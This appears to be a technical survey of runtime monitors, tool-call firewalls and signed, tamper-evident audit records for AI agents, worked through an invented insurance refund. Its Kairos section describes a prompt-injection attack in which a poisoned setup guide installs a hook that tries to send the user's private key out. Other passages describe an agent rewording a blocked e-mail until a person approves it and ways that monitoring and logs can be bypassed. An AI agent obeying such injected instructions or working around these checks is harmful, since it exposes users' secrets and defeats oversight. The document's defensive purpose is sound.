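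Some researchers save work by checking only random parts of a computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* does this with a proof of about 3.4 MB that takes 12 milliseconds to check. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, applies sampling to ordinary decimal arithmetic, so the provider can leave its serving software unchanged. Under Song's default settings, a provider could compute just under half of each reply wrongly, or replace just under half of its tokens, and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song argues that the usual cost-cutting measures, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect far more than half of the computation. That is plausible for a provider cutting costs, but an attacker who wants to change one account number needs to alter only a few tokens.

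## Deciding, acting and recording as one step

Attestation can show which code handled the 180-euro refund, but an auditor also needs a record of the refund itself. Operators usually get one by running a separate program that logs each payment after the payment service makes it. If the logger crashes or its disk fills up, the refunds continue but are missing from the log.

The layer can instead hold the refund back until it has stored the record. The record is then a by-product of execution, meaning that the operation cannot complete without it. More exactly, in every possible run of the system, even one that ends in a crash, each protected effect happens only after its record has reached storage that survives a crash. A record held only in the layer's memory when the payment goes out doesn't count, because a power cut would erase it.

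Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that the enforcing layer is the natural place to make such records. Someone who inspects the code before deployment doesn't know what the agent will do, and an investigator can't recreate evidence that nobody captured. Only a component in the path of the action can both observe it and create protected evidence as it happens. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) likewise puts its check before the call, unlike monitoring tools such as LangSmith, which log a failure only after the call has finished.

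### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and can only stop it. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next or might have done instead. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which say that some bad event never happens. Write $P(\sigma)$ if the run $\sigma$ satisfies the policy. Then $P$ is a safety property if

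$$\neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \sigma' \preceq \sigma \;\; \forall\, \tau \succeq \sigma' : \neg P(\tau).$$

In words, every bad run $\sigma$ has a finite beginning $\sigma'$ such that every run $\tau$ starting with $\sigma'$ is also bad. Examples of safety properties are "The assistant never refunds more than 500 euros" and Schneider's example that a program must not send a message once it has read a file.

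The by-product property is also a safety property, because once 180 euros have left without a record, a later record cannot change the order of events. A simple monitor can therefore enforce the property by blocking each payment until its record is stored.

A monitor can't enforce the rule "Every approved refund eventually reaches the customer." However long the customer has waited, the payment may still come, so the monitor can never declare a violation, and stopping the assistant wouldn't pay her anyway. A five-day deadline would turn the rule into a safety property, but a monitor can't keep the deadline from passing. Schneider acknowledges that monitors cannot enforce some safety properties.

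*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more powerful monitor, the "edit automaton", which can suppress an action and insert one of its own. It can therefore hold back a series of actions while making them appear to the program to have succeeded, and carry them out only once the series proves valid. Databases use the same technique when they collect changes in a temporary file before committing them.

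Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program that acts must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce this rule, because the audit is still missing when the program takes its first step. An edit automaton holds back every action until the audit arrives, so no outsider observes an unaudited action. They extend this method to any policy under which a run consists of complete transactions, such as a refund followed by its record.

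However, a monitor that waits for every transaction to finish can wait forever when transactions overlap. Ligatti and colleagues consider a program that must eventually close every resource it opens, but always opens a new one before closing the previous one. Each resource does get closed, but another is always open by then, so a monitor that waits until all are closed would hold everything back forever. The insurer's refunds can overlap in the same way. If some refund is always awaiting confirmation, a monitor that preserves the order of events can't enforce "every refund has a confirmed outcome" by waiting until all of them do. The insurer has to check for missing outcomes afterwards.

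A more practical limit is that a monitor can't put off its decision about an action when the program's next step depends on an outside system's reply. In Ligatti and colleagues' example, a monitor can't pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the program to react to the reply, and then decide not to send it, because only a sent message gets a real reply. A bank transfer has the same problem if the next step depends on the bank's answer.

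### Holding effects back in Kairos

*Kairos*, a research system from October 2026, applies this idea to AI agents. Suppose a coding agent sets up a project by following an online guide, and an attacker has altered the guide to include a step that installs a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone commits code. Allowing the hook would plant the attacker's script, but refusing all hooks would break ordinary work because many legitimate projects use them.

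Kairos postpones the decision about the hook by keeping it only in a staged copy of the project's files, while the agent continues as if the hook were installed. When the agent commits code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The policy blocks that request, which gives Kairos enough evidence to discard the hook.

The agent runs in a small virtual machine with three channels to the outside, for files, network traffic and the user's terminal. For each effect, the monitor on the host has three options:

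- It refuses the effect if a rule forbids it.
- It releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source, and the destination may receive the data.
- It defers anything else to an "oracle", which can be a second language model or a person.

The monitor could release the 180-euro refund at once if the account number came from the insurer's customer database, which is trusted under the policy. If the number appeared only in the customer's message, the monitor would defer the refund.

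A deferred file change stays in the staged copy, and a log of the earlier contents lets Kairos undo it. A deferred network request waits at a proxy while the agent receives a stand-in reply. A request that fetches a web page can't wait because the agent needs the real page, so the oracle must decide before the request leaves. The oracle can't override a refusal, and if its answer is missing or unreadable, the monitor refuses the effect. After a refusal, the agent's memory still contains the stand-in reply, so Kairos has to notify the agent that the effect never happened.

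The researchers tested Kairos on three benchmarks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In AutoDojo, the attacker also rewrites those instructions over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Kairos | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
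| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

A strict version of Kairos that refused everything the policy couldn't approve was about as secure on AgentDojo but completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks. Deferral and the oracle allowed the full version to complete more. They helped less when later steps depended on something Kairos was still holding. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1% of its work under attack with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request, and the oracle increased token use by 17.7% when there was no attack.

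These figures provide little evidence about confinement. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers replaced the virtual machine's boundary with an adapter and ran only the policy, the holding logic and the oracle. They ran each configuration once. Confinement depends on the assumption that no other channels exist. Kairos also releases all traffic to the model provider unchecked, so the agent might still leak files to that provider using an attacker's API key.

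The researchers also claim that the boundary produces a complete record of the agent's effects and of each decision. This is plausible because nothing leaves before the monitor releases it, but they didn't test it. A complete record would also require the monitor to store each entry before releasing the effect. Like any other layer, Kairos can't control the money once it has released a payment request.

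### A crash between the record and the payment

After the layer approves the refund, it still has to write a record in its own storage and get the payment service to move 180 euros. These two steps happen on different machines, so one comes first, and the layer can lose power in between.

If the layer records a refund and then crashes before paying it, the insurer's log contains "refunded 180 euros" while the customer is still waiting for the money. Paying first is worse. If the layer crashes before recording the payment, the auditor has no sign that anything happened, and the layer may pay again after a restart because it has no record of the first payment.

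If the insurer kept its payment ledger and its records in one database, it could write both in a single transaction, which the database completes entirely or not at all. Deciding, acting and recording would then be one step. But an outside payment service doesn't normally take part in the insurer's database transactions, so the insurer needs a procedure that can recover from a crash at any point.

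The by-product property requires the record to come first. The layer can keep that record truthful by writing only what it knows at the time, namely that it is about to request a payment:

1. The layer gives the refund a number that nothing else will ever use, say RF-208. It signs an intent record with this number, the exact action and its decision, and waits until the record is in permanent storage.
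2. It sends the payment request with the number RF-208, along with the permit if the service checks permits.
3. The payment service pays RF-208 at most once, as with Zheng and Yang's retry numbers, and stores the number in the same transaction as the payment.
4. The layer writes an outcome record that refers to the intent record and contains the service's reply.
5. After a restart, and at regular intervals, the layer lists every intent record without an outcome and asks the service what happened to each number.

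| When the layer crashes | What exists afterwards | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intent record is stored | No record and no payment | The harness can propose the refund again |
| After the intent record, before the request | An intent record only | Send the request under RF-208 |
| After the request, before the reply | An intent record and perhaps a payment | Ask about RF-208, and send it again if unpaid |
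| After the reply, before the outcome record | An intent record and a payment | Ask about RF-208 and write the outcome |

The layer can't use its own storage to tell the last three cases apart, because each leaves an intent record with no outcome. Only the payment service can confirm what happened, and the layer can use the intent record to work out what to ask it. Nian and colleagues raise a related problem with agent logs, which often don't show whether a step never occurred or just wasn't recorded. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each step may be needed.

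The layer must also not close the case on a "not paid" answer alone, because the original request might still be travelling through the network. The payment could go through a second later and make the record false. Sending the request again is safe because the service pays only once for RF-208. If the insurer wants to abandon the refund instead, it should wait until the permit for the original request has expired or ask the service to block the number.

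Reconciliation should also check that every payment has an intent record. A payment without one may mean that something bypassed the layer, or that the layer lost data it had reported as stored.

### When the payment service does not cooperate

This depends on the payment service accepting the insurer's numbers and answering queries about them. If it does neither and a request for 180 euros times out, retrying may pay the customer 360 euros, while not retrying may leave her with nothing. No record format removes this choice, and the layer can truthfully record only "outcome unknown".

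A bank statement may settle the question days later, but not if the customer was also due another refund of 180 euros, because the insurer can't tell which of the two the statement shows. An employee then has to investigate.

The monitor in *Agenra* uses up a permit before the call and deducts the attempt from the agent's quota at the same time. This prevents double payments, but it means some payments are missed. In the paper's main example, an agent is allowed to send one report to Alice. If the mail tool fails, the monitor blocks a second attempt, even though Alice may have received nothing. Under this rule, someone would have to authorise a new attempt whenever one of the insurer's refunds fails, which seems reasonable for large sums but tedious for small ones. The proofs assume that the system processes one call at a time.

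### Refusals, retries and approvals

A log that contains only completed actions can make an agent's behaviour look better than it was. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and then sends an e-mail. A policy check had blocked the first version of the e-mail. The agent then changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second version. An auditor who has only the sent e-mail can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them.

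Several designs therefore record refusals as well. *Governed MCP* adds an entry to its hash chain for every decision, including rejections of calls with unknown tool names. *Mandato* (2026) describes a proxy that stores each permission or denial with the evidence for it, but offers an evaluation plan rather than results.

Refusals are harder to record reliably than payments. The layer can hold a payment until its record is stored, but a refusal has no effect to hold back. If the layer refuses a refund and crashes before recording the refusal, no money moves, so nobody can detect the missing record from the payment service's list. The insurer can reduce this risk by having the layer store every proposal before applying the policy. When the layer restarts after a crash, it can then find any proposal that has no recorded decision.

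The records also need to show how attempts are related. If the harness repeats a request after a timeout, it is still the same refund and should keep the number RF-208. If the assistant proposes 450 euros after the layer has refused 5,000, that is a new action, and its record should link to the refusal. Otherwise a customer could probe the limits repeatedly and leave what looks like a series of unrelated requests.

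Human approvals belong in the same sequence. The layer records that the refund is waiting for approval, then who approved exactly which action, and then the intent to pay. Shah and Kathrotia include an identifier for each approval and a count of how often the system has used it, which reveals when an approval has been used twice. They also cite a study that replayed recorded agent runs through a policy checker. The logs rarely contained approvals and never timestamps, so for rules that depend on earlier events, the checker could do little more than flag risky types of action.

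In *Agenra*, the monitor ties each approval to one stored value. Like an exact permit, an approval fails if the agent edits the report afterwards, but it also fails if the agent produces the report again with identical text. The monitor can check that an approval exists and hasn't been used before, but it doesn't check whether the reviewer made a good decision.

### When part of the layer fails

To preserve the by-product property, the layer must refuse refunds whenever it can't store records, even if its policy engine works perfectly. This is easy to get wrong because programmers often hold log entries in memory and write them in batches to save time. A layer that pays refunds before writing the entries to storage fails open, since a crash would erase the records of refunds already paid.

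Shah and Kathrotia warn that an attacker could flood a harness with events until its log buffer overflows and it skips records. They leave flooding as an open problem. If the recorder fails closed, the same flood stops refunds instead.

Policy checks can fail open too. *AEGIS* (2026), a gateway extension meant to prevent agents from overusing services, stores a description of each tool so that it can interpret the tool's parameters. If it has no description of a tool, it treats requests to that tool as outside its policy and doesn't check them against its limits, whereas a gateway that failed closed would refuse them. A tool added later could therefore escape AEGIS's limits until the system has processed it.

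### AEGIS, a firewall for tool calls

Two unrelated systems with almost the same name combine decisions and records. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source firewall for tool calls. Once a developer adds two lines to the agent's program, AEGIS intercepts each model reply that contains a tool call and sends the call to a gateway. The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments, searches it for 22 patterns typical of attacks, and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or marks it as pending.

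The whole agent pauses while a call awaits review, and AEGIS checks for a decision every two seconds for up to five minutes. The reviewer sees the tool's name, its full arguments and the signs of risk. AEGIS records blocked calls and reviews as well as allowed calls. It signs each entry with a key specific to that agent and links the entries in a hash chain.

In tests by Yuan and colleagues, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks they had collected. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, all database queries that used the word "OR" in a way that resembled an attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. *Auditable Agents*, which shares two authors with this work, reports the same median, so the two papers probably describe the same measurement. The attack tests show that the patterns catch known attacks. They would not catch a well-formed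 refund to the wrong account, so the insurer would have to write its own policy for that case.

AEGIS doesn't cover tool calls made outside the program it instruments, despite the paper's subtitle, "No Tool Call Left Unchecked". The agent waits for the gateway's decision, but Yuan and colleagues don't say whether it also waits for the signed record to reach permanent storage. If it doesn't, a crash could leave a payment unrecorded.

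### Aegis, a sealed policy with automatic shutdown

*Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) describes a different architecture, Aegis, from the company SPQR Technologies. When the agent starts, Aegis ties it to a sealed policy that no single administrator can change. Everything the agent sends out must pass through one gate, which requires a fresh cryptographic proof that the action complies with the policy. Mazzocchetti reports a median of 238 milliseconds to verify a proof and about 9.4 milliseconds of added delay per publication, measured on the company's own system.

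The published pseudocode executes an approved action, then appends the proof to the log. A crash between these steps would leave an executed action with no proof in the log. Swapping the two lines would fix this, but the log entry would then have to describe an intended action, and the outcome would need a separate entry.

Aegis also reacts far more drastically than AEGIS to a bad proposal. If an action violates the policy, or the system is too uncertain about it, Aegis locks the gate, signs a shutdown certificate and seals the log. Mazzocchetti writes that no administrator can intervene, although a group of validators can vote to restore the system. The shutdown leaves a clear record of the final refusal, but at the insurer, a customer could shut down the claims assistant for everyone by persuading it to propose one forbidden refund.

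## What a signed record contains

The layer must store a signed record of its decision before the insurer pays the 180-euro refund RF-208. An auditor may open that record two years later, after the insurer has replaced the model and rewritten its rules, and she can then establish only what the record's fields allow.

### One record for the refund

The values below continue the invented example.

| Field | Value | Question it answers | What nobody can show without it |
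|---|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | REC-90417, for refund RF-208 | Which decision is this? | That a later payment belongs to this decision |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 09:14:22 UTC | When did the layer decide? | Which rules and which signing key applied |
| Issuer | The insurer's layer, key K-7 | Who vouches for the record? | Whose public key should verify it |
| Agent | Claims assistant, release 3.4 | Which program asked? | That the request came from the assistant |
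| Acted for | Customer 1182 | On whose behalf? | Whether the money went to the customer who asked |
| Model and version | The model's name and dated version | Which model proposed it? | Which refunds to re-examine if that version proves faulty |
| Input hash | Hash of the full prompt | What did the model read? | That a stored prompt is the one the model received |
| Output hash | Hash of the model's reply | What did the model propose? | Whether the model or the harness chose the amount |
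| Action and arguments | Refund of 18,000 cents, EUR, to account C-4471, for payment P-2093 | What exactly did the layer judge? | That it approved 180 euros and not 1,800 |
| Policy version | Version 12, with a hash of its files | Which rules did it apply? | That the refund satisfied the rules of that day |
| Decision | Allow | What did the layer decide? | Whether it allowed or refused the refund |
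| Previous record | Hash of REC-90416 | What came just before? | That nobody removed a record from the middle of the log |
| Signature | 64 bytes | Did the issuer write this? | That the other twelve fields are genuine |

The layer doesn't observe all of these values directly. In front of the payment service, it gets the model's identity and the contents of the prompt and reply only from the harness, so a compromised harness could make it sign false values. The insurer can have the gateway in front of the model write a record too, so that the auditor can compare the output hashes in the two records. *AIR v1* (2026) defines a record that gives stronger evidence about the model by tying the model's identity, the input and the output to a hardware attestation. It doesn't yet cover attestation of GPUs, which run most large models.

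Published formats require much less than the table lists. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a format called ACTA for decisions about tool calls. Its payload requires only a type, a time, an issuer, a tool name and a decision. A valid ACTA record could therefore show that the layer allowed a call to the refund tool at 09:14 without showing whether the refund was for 2 euros or 500.

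Farley keeps raw arguments out of the record for privacy, but an optional hash of the tool's input would tie the record to a specific amount and account. A second optional hash helps auditors match records of the same action from different systems. It covers the agent, the type of action, the required permissions and the time, but not the arguments, so it can't replace the hash of the input.

A policy version number is weak evidence on its own because only the insurer knows what version 12 contained. In Farley's design, the layer hashes each policy file separately, lists the names and hashes in a fixed order, and hashes that list. It hashes the files separately because joining them first, though simpler, would give files containing "ab" and "c" the same hash as files containing "a" and "bc". An auditor who has the policy files can recompute the final hash without asking the insurer.

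### Two texts with the same meaning

Most of these records use JSON, a text format for named values. These two JSON texts both describe 180 euros:

`{"amount_cents":18000,"currency":"EUR"}`

`{"currency": "EUR", "amount_cents": 18000}`

Reordering the names in a JSON object or changing the spaces between them doesn't change what the object means, but it gives the text an unrelated hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of `{}`, an empty JSON object, begins with 44136fa3. With a line break after the closing brace, the hash begins with ca3d163b.

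Signatures also depend on the exact bytes. If a database stored the record and returned it with different spacing, the signature check would fail even though the content was the same. Signers and verifiers therefore agree on a canonical encoding, as the layer and the payment service do for permits. Farley uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which sorts the names, removes the spaces between elements and sets one way to write numbers and special characters. JCS turns both texts above into the first one.

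Decimal fractions can still cause problems. Gomes Marques (2026), in *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents*, adapts ACTA for regulated companies. He reports that widely used Python, Go and Java libraries write some decimal numbers differently, so two programs can produce different canonical forms of the same content. He therefore bans decimal fractions from the signed content and requires text or whole numbers instead. This rule would allow the insurer's 18,000 cents but reject one of Farley's sample records, which contains an amount of 99.50 dollars.

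Accented letters are another source of mismatches. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. JCS leaves both forms unchanged, whereas *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) first converts all text to the one-character form. Nelson recommends JCS as a compatible implementation, but a program that applied only JCS to a name with a separate accent would compute a different hash.

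### Signing and verifying

The layer signs the record in four steps:

1. It puts every field except the signature into one JSON object, the payload.
2. It converts the payload to its canonical form.
3. It applies its private key to those bytes. The usual algorithm, Ed25519, returns a 64-byte signature.
4. It attaches the signature, the name of the algorithm and an identifier for the key.

The auditor then verifies it:

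1. She reads the key identifier and gets the matching public key from a source she already trusts.
2. She converts the payload she received to its canonical form.
3. She checks the signature against those bytes.
4. She hashes the stored prompt, reply and policy files and compares the results with the hashes in the record.
5. She hashes the previous record and compares the result with the link.

Once she has the public key and the files, she can do all this offline. If the insurer has deleted the prompt, she can still verify the signature, but she can learn very little from the input hash.

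The signer and verifier also need to agree on which bytes the signature covers. Farley's instructions in the previous version of ACTA contradicted each other on this. Michael Msebenzi, a reviewer, found the contradiction by building an independent verifier. Two layouts remain in use, and a verifier that applies one layout's rule to the other rejects genuine records.

Nelson's format includes a copy of the exact signed bytes so that verifiers can skip the conversion to canonical form. A verifier that does this must read the permissions from that copy, because the signature check would still pass if an attacker had edited the ordinary fields next to it.

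### Why the public key must come from outside the record

Checking a signature with a public key stored in the record doesn't prove that the record is unaltered, because someone who can edit the record can replace both the signature and the key. Suppose an administrator changes the amount from 180 to 1,800 euros. The old signature no longer matches, so he generates a new key pair, signs the altered record and inserts the new public key. An auditor who uses the key in the record will find the signature valid.

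Farley considers such a signature worse than none because it gives false assurance. He prohibited the practice after a public test of an earlier version exposed the problem. The auditor can instead get the key from the insurer's authenticated website or use a copy she saved earlier. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) leaves the key in the record but requires the verifier to compare it with a trusted copy.

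An administrator who also controls the website could publish the new key there. Gomes Marques recommends adding a fingerprint of the signing key to the signed content, so that verifiers notice a substituted key. But someone who re-signs an altered record can also insert the new key's fingerprint. A copy of the key that the auditor saved before the dispute protects her better.

The same reasoning applies to evidence within a record. Farley lets the layer attach supporting statements, for example one from the billing system that the customer paid twice. The layer's signature shows only that the layer included the statement. The statement counts as independent evidence only if it has its own signature, the auditor obtains the key for it separately, and she has reason to believe that the layer's operator doesn't control that key. The insurer runs both the layer and the billing system, so a statement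 signed by the customer's bank would be more convincing.

### Keeping, replacing and revoking the signing key

None of these checks detects a false record signed with the genuine key. The harness must therefore be unable to use the key, or it could sign records of decisions that the layer never made. A hardware keystore prevents copying of the key but not misuse, so it should accept signing requests only from the layer.

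An outside company can also hold the signing key. In Gomes Marques's design, the operator's software, here the insurer's, sends a signing request to a platform, which fills in certain fields and discards any values the operator supplied for them. An administrator at the insurer then has no key for re-signing an old record. The platform still relies on the insurer's software to report the action accurately.

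Replacing the key regularly limits how many records a theft can affect. The insurer generates a new key pair and publishes the new public key. Farley recommends publishing the dates each key becomes valid and expires. The insurer can destroy the old private key, but it has to keep the old public key available for as long as it keeps the records, or nobody will be able to verify them.

Revoking a stolen key is harder. Suppose a thief copies the key on 1 October and the insurer notices on 10 October. The insurer can tell people not to trust records signed with the key after 1 October. But the thief can sign a new record and date it September, because the signer chooses the time written in the record. Farley accepts that every record signed with a compromised key becomes suspect. Chueayen points out the same danger for records kept over many years and leaves key replacement and revocation outside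 the format.

An independent timestamp largely solves this. The layer sends a hash of the signed record to a timestamping service, which signs the hash along with the time on its own clock. A September timestamp shows that the record existed before the theft, and the thief can't get a September timestamp for a record forged in October. Gomes Marques makes a timestamp mandatory, either from such a service or through OpenTimestamps, which anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. His rules allow up to seven days for the OpenTimestamps anchoring. But he also lets issuers run their own timestamping service, and a timestamp from the insurer's own service adds little if the insurer is under suspicion.

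### Authority, decision and outcome

A complete account of the refund needs three records, made at different times:

- **Authority.** In September, a claims manager signs a statement that the assistant may issue refunds until 31 December but may not change bank details.
- **Decision.** On 5 October, the layer signs the record in the table above.
- **Outcome.** After the payment, the layer signs a record of the payment service's reply, as described in the previous section.

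The manager's statement doesn't show that anyone received a refund, and the payment record doesn't show who allowed it.

In Nelson's draft, which covers authority, a person signs a statement that lists the permitted and forbidden operations, the period of validity and a hash of the instructions the operator intends to give the agent. The statement must enter an append-only log before the agent may act. The log's timestamp is the official one, so the signer can't backdate the statement.

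This log contains a hash of the operator's stated instructions. To prove that the operator departed from them, a verifier also needs to know which instructions the agent actually received. That information normally comes from the operator, unless attested hardware reports it. Nelson's claim that the log lets anyone prove a departure without further trust is therefore too strong.

ACTA records decisions, and Farley warns that "allow" means only that the layer gave permission. Chueayen's format could easily mislead a reader because its "outcome" field contains a decision, which is "ALLOWED", "BLOCKED" or, if the issuer detected a runaway loop, "SUPPRESSED". Gomes Marques adds a later record with a hash of the result, and Sirkkavaara (2026), in *The Vaara Receipt*, links each execution record to the corresponding decision.

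### Signatures that only the issuer can check

Some signatures in AI systems are useless to an outside auditor. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes two from model providers. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning blocks, and Google attaches a similar signature to its models' reasoning and tool calls. The harness sends these back with its next request, and the provider's servers check that they are genuine. Gemini 3 Pro rejects the request if a required signature is missing.

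This stops a harness from inserting invented reasoning into a conversation. But if the insurer shows such a block to a regulator, the regulator can't verify it without the provider's help. Ansari describes this kind of signing as "not third-party-verifiable provenance". The shared-secret codes in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* are also unsuitable for verification by outsiders.

Ansari rates the signing of tool calls and reasoning as "currently deployable" because two of the four providers in the study offer it. This rating covers only signatures that the provider checks itself. Ansari says a version that outsiders could verify would need further specification. A second rater placed the whole mechanism one step lower on the scale.

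By contrast, anyone with the insurer's public key can verify the refund record, even if the insurer has since gone out of business.

### The draft formats of 2026

Farley, Gomes Marques, Chueayen and Nelson each published their format as an individual Internet-Draft. None is an adopted standard, and each version expires after about six months unless its author replaces it. The official document tracker lists Farley's and Gomes Marques's drafts with no publication stream, so neither was on a track to become a standard.

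| | Farley: ACTA | Gomes Marques: Asqav profile | Chueayen: attestation receipts | Nelson: delegation receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main kind of record | Decision about a tool call | Decision, with a separate record for the result | Decision about a model invocation | Authority granted beforehand |
| What identifies the request | Tool name, with an optional hash of the input | Tool name, with required hashes of the action and its data | Hash of the request to the model | Lists of permitted and forbidden operations |
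| Rules in force | Optional hash of the policy files | Required hash of the policy | List of policy names, which may be empty | Hash of the operator's instructions |
| Canonical encoding | JCS | JCS without decimal fractions | Own rules, close to JCS | Own rules, with normalised letters |
| Link to the previous record | Optional, covers the whole record | Required, covers only the payload | Optional, defined by the issuer | Through the log |
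| Outside evidence of time | Optional | Required | None | Required, through the log |
| Version | 03, 29 August 2026 | 08, 31 August 2026 | 02, 8 August 2026 | 09, May 2026 |
| Author's company | ScopeBlind | Asqav | Aqta Technologies | Authproof |

Nelson published version 10 on 13 June.

All four authors have a commercial interest in their formats. Farley lists eleven implementations of ACTA, but eight come from his own ScopeBlind and Veritas Acta, and none of the other three signs records. Gomes Marques's software, described in Help Net Security's *Asqav*, has a free tier for signing agents' actions. Nelson's draft advertises Authproof's hosted service. Chueayen's format requires an estimate, in euros, of the costs prevented. This field is kept for compatibility with existing issuers, but Chueayen excludes it from the security claim and advises new issuers to enter zero.

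The formats are also not fully compatible. Gomes Marques's records don't meet the rules in Farley's latest version of ACTA, although he writes that they remain valid ACTA records. They have an extra section for timestamps, a different notation for the signature and a different method of computing the link to the previous record. A verifier built for ACTA would therefore report broken links in an Asqav chain even if nobody had altered it. Gomes Marques presented his rule for the link as ACTA's own in July, but called it a deliberate override six weeks later.

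An insurer that adopts one of these formats should store the exact version of the specification and a working verifier with its records, because that version may expire long before an auditor needs it.

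## Showing that no record is missing

Suppose an auditor asks the insurer for all its refund records from 5 October. The layer made 4,000 decisions that day, but an administrator has deleted REC-90417, the record of the 180-euro refund, so she receives 3,999 records. Every signature she checks is valid because each signature covers only its own record.

Deletion from the middle is one of four faults that signatures on single records can't reveal:

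| Fault | What the administrator does | What readers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion from the middle | Removes REC-90417 | Everything except that record |
| Cut at the end | Removes everything after REC-90416 | A shorter log |
| Rewriting | Removes REC-90417, changes the later records to fit and signs them again | A log with no visible gap |
| Split view | Keeps both the original log and the rewritten one | One version for the auditor, another for the regulator |

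Anyone who can write to the storage can delete records. The administrator also needs the signing key to rewrite the log, and the insurer may well control that key because it runs the layer.

### Numbers and chains

The simplest defence is a sequence number in the signed part of each record. An auditor who finds 90416 followed by 90418 knows that a record is missing, and an administrator without the signing key can't renumber the rest. But deleting records from the end of the log leaves no gap, and someone with the key can renumber everything. A crash can also cause a gap if the layer has assigned a number but not yet stored the record. The layer should therefore assign the number as it stores the record, and each copy of the layer needs its own series.

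The link to the previous record, which the refund record already contains, makes the log a hash chain. If $r_i$ is the content of record $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}),$$

where $\|$ joins the two pieces of data. Deleting a record breaks the link after it. To repair the chain, the administrator has to recompute every later hash and re-sign every later record. With the key, a program can do this for a day's refunds in seconds, but the last hash will be different. That hash is only 32 bytes long, yet it fixes the content and order of everything before it, so one outside copy is enough to expose a rewritten history.

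*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed such links to stop a timestamping service from backdating documents, and relied on copies held outside the service. Each customer's certificate contained data from the previous customer's request, so if the service added a document to last year's sequence, the sequence would no longer match the certificates its customers already held.

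*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes how to protect the entries a machine logged before an intruder took it over. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then hashes that key to make the next one and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 can't compute the earlier keys, so he can't alter the first 1,000 entries unnoticed. He can delete the last 50, but he can't continue the log from there because he lacks the key for entry 951. A trusted second machine holds the first key and checks the log. The scheme works well against intruders, but not against an insurer that holds the first key itself.

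### A tree of eight records

To prove that a record is in a hash-chained log, an auditor needs every later link, up to the last hash. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens this path by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root.

SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so the tree below uses a toy function that multiplies the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. The bottom numbers are invented fingerprints of eight records, R1 to R8. For example, 12 and 45 give 36 + 315 = 351, so the number above them is 51.

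```
                     88
               /            \
         19                      33
      /      \                /      \
   51          38          17          26
  /  \        /  \        /  \        /  \
12    45    83    27    60    91    36    74
R1    R2    R3    R4    R5    R6    R7    R8
```

Suppose the auditor has the root, 88, from a source she trusts, and wants to know whether R3 is in the log. She computes the record's fingerprint, 83. The operator sends her three other numbers, 27, 51 and 33, and tells her on which side each belongs. She then works upwards:

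1. 3 × 83 + 7 × 27 = 438, which gives 38.
2. 3 × 51 + 7 × 38 = 419, which gives 19.
3. 3 × 19 + 7 × 33 = 288, which gives 88.

The result matches the root, so R3 is in the log. The three numbers used in this check are called an inclusion proof. If someone had altered R3 and its fingerprint were now 84, the same steps would give 41, 40 and finally 51 instead of 88. An operator could easily invent numbers that lead from a false record to 88 with the toy function, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

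Real trees also hash records and pairs differently, so that nobody can pass off an inner node as a record. Vega's *Transparency log*, the documentation of a software-package cache, gives the usual rule of putting a zero byte before a record and a one byte before a pair. The rule comes from the public logs of website certificates.

Doubling the number of records in a tree adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 1,048,576 records (2<sup>20</sup>), slightly more than a day of the insurer's model invocations, needs a proof of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. In a hash chain of the same length, the proof for an early record would take about 34 megabytes. A year of invocations, 365 million records, needs at most 29 hashes in a tree, or 928 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports a similar difference. In a log of 80 million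 events, the paper's tree needed a proof of 3 kilobytes, while a chain might need 800 megabytes.

An inclusion proof helps a customer who has kept a copy of her refund record, because the insurer can't produce a valid proof for a record it has removed. It doesn't help if the insurer held the only copy, since nobody knows which record to ask about.

### Consistency proofs

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the auditor noted the root on Monday, when the log had only six records. At that point, the tree joined 19 with 17, and 3 × 19 + 7 × 17 = 176, so Monday's root was 76. On Tuesday, the log has eight records and its root is 88. The operator sends her 19, 17 and 26, and she makes two calculations:

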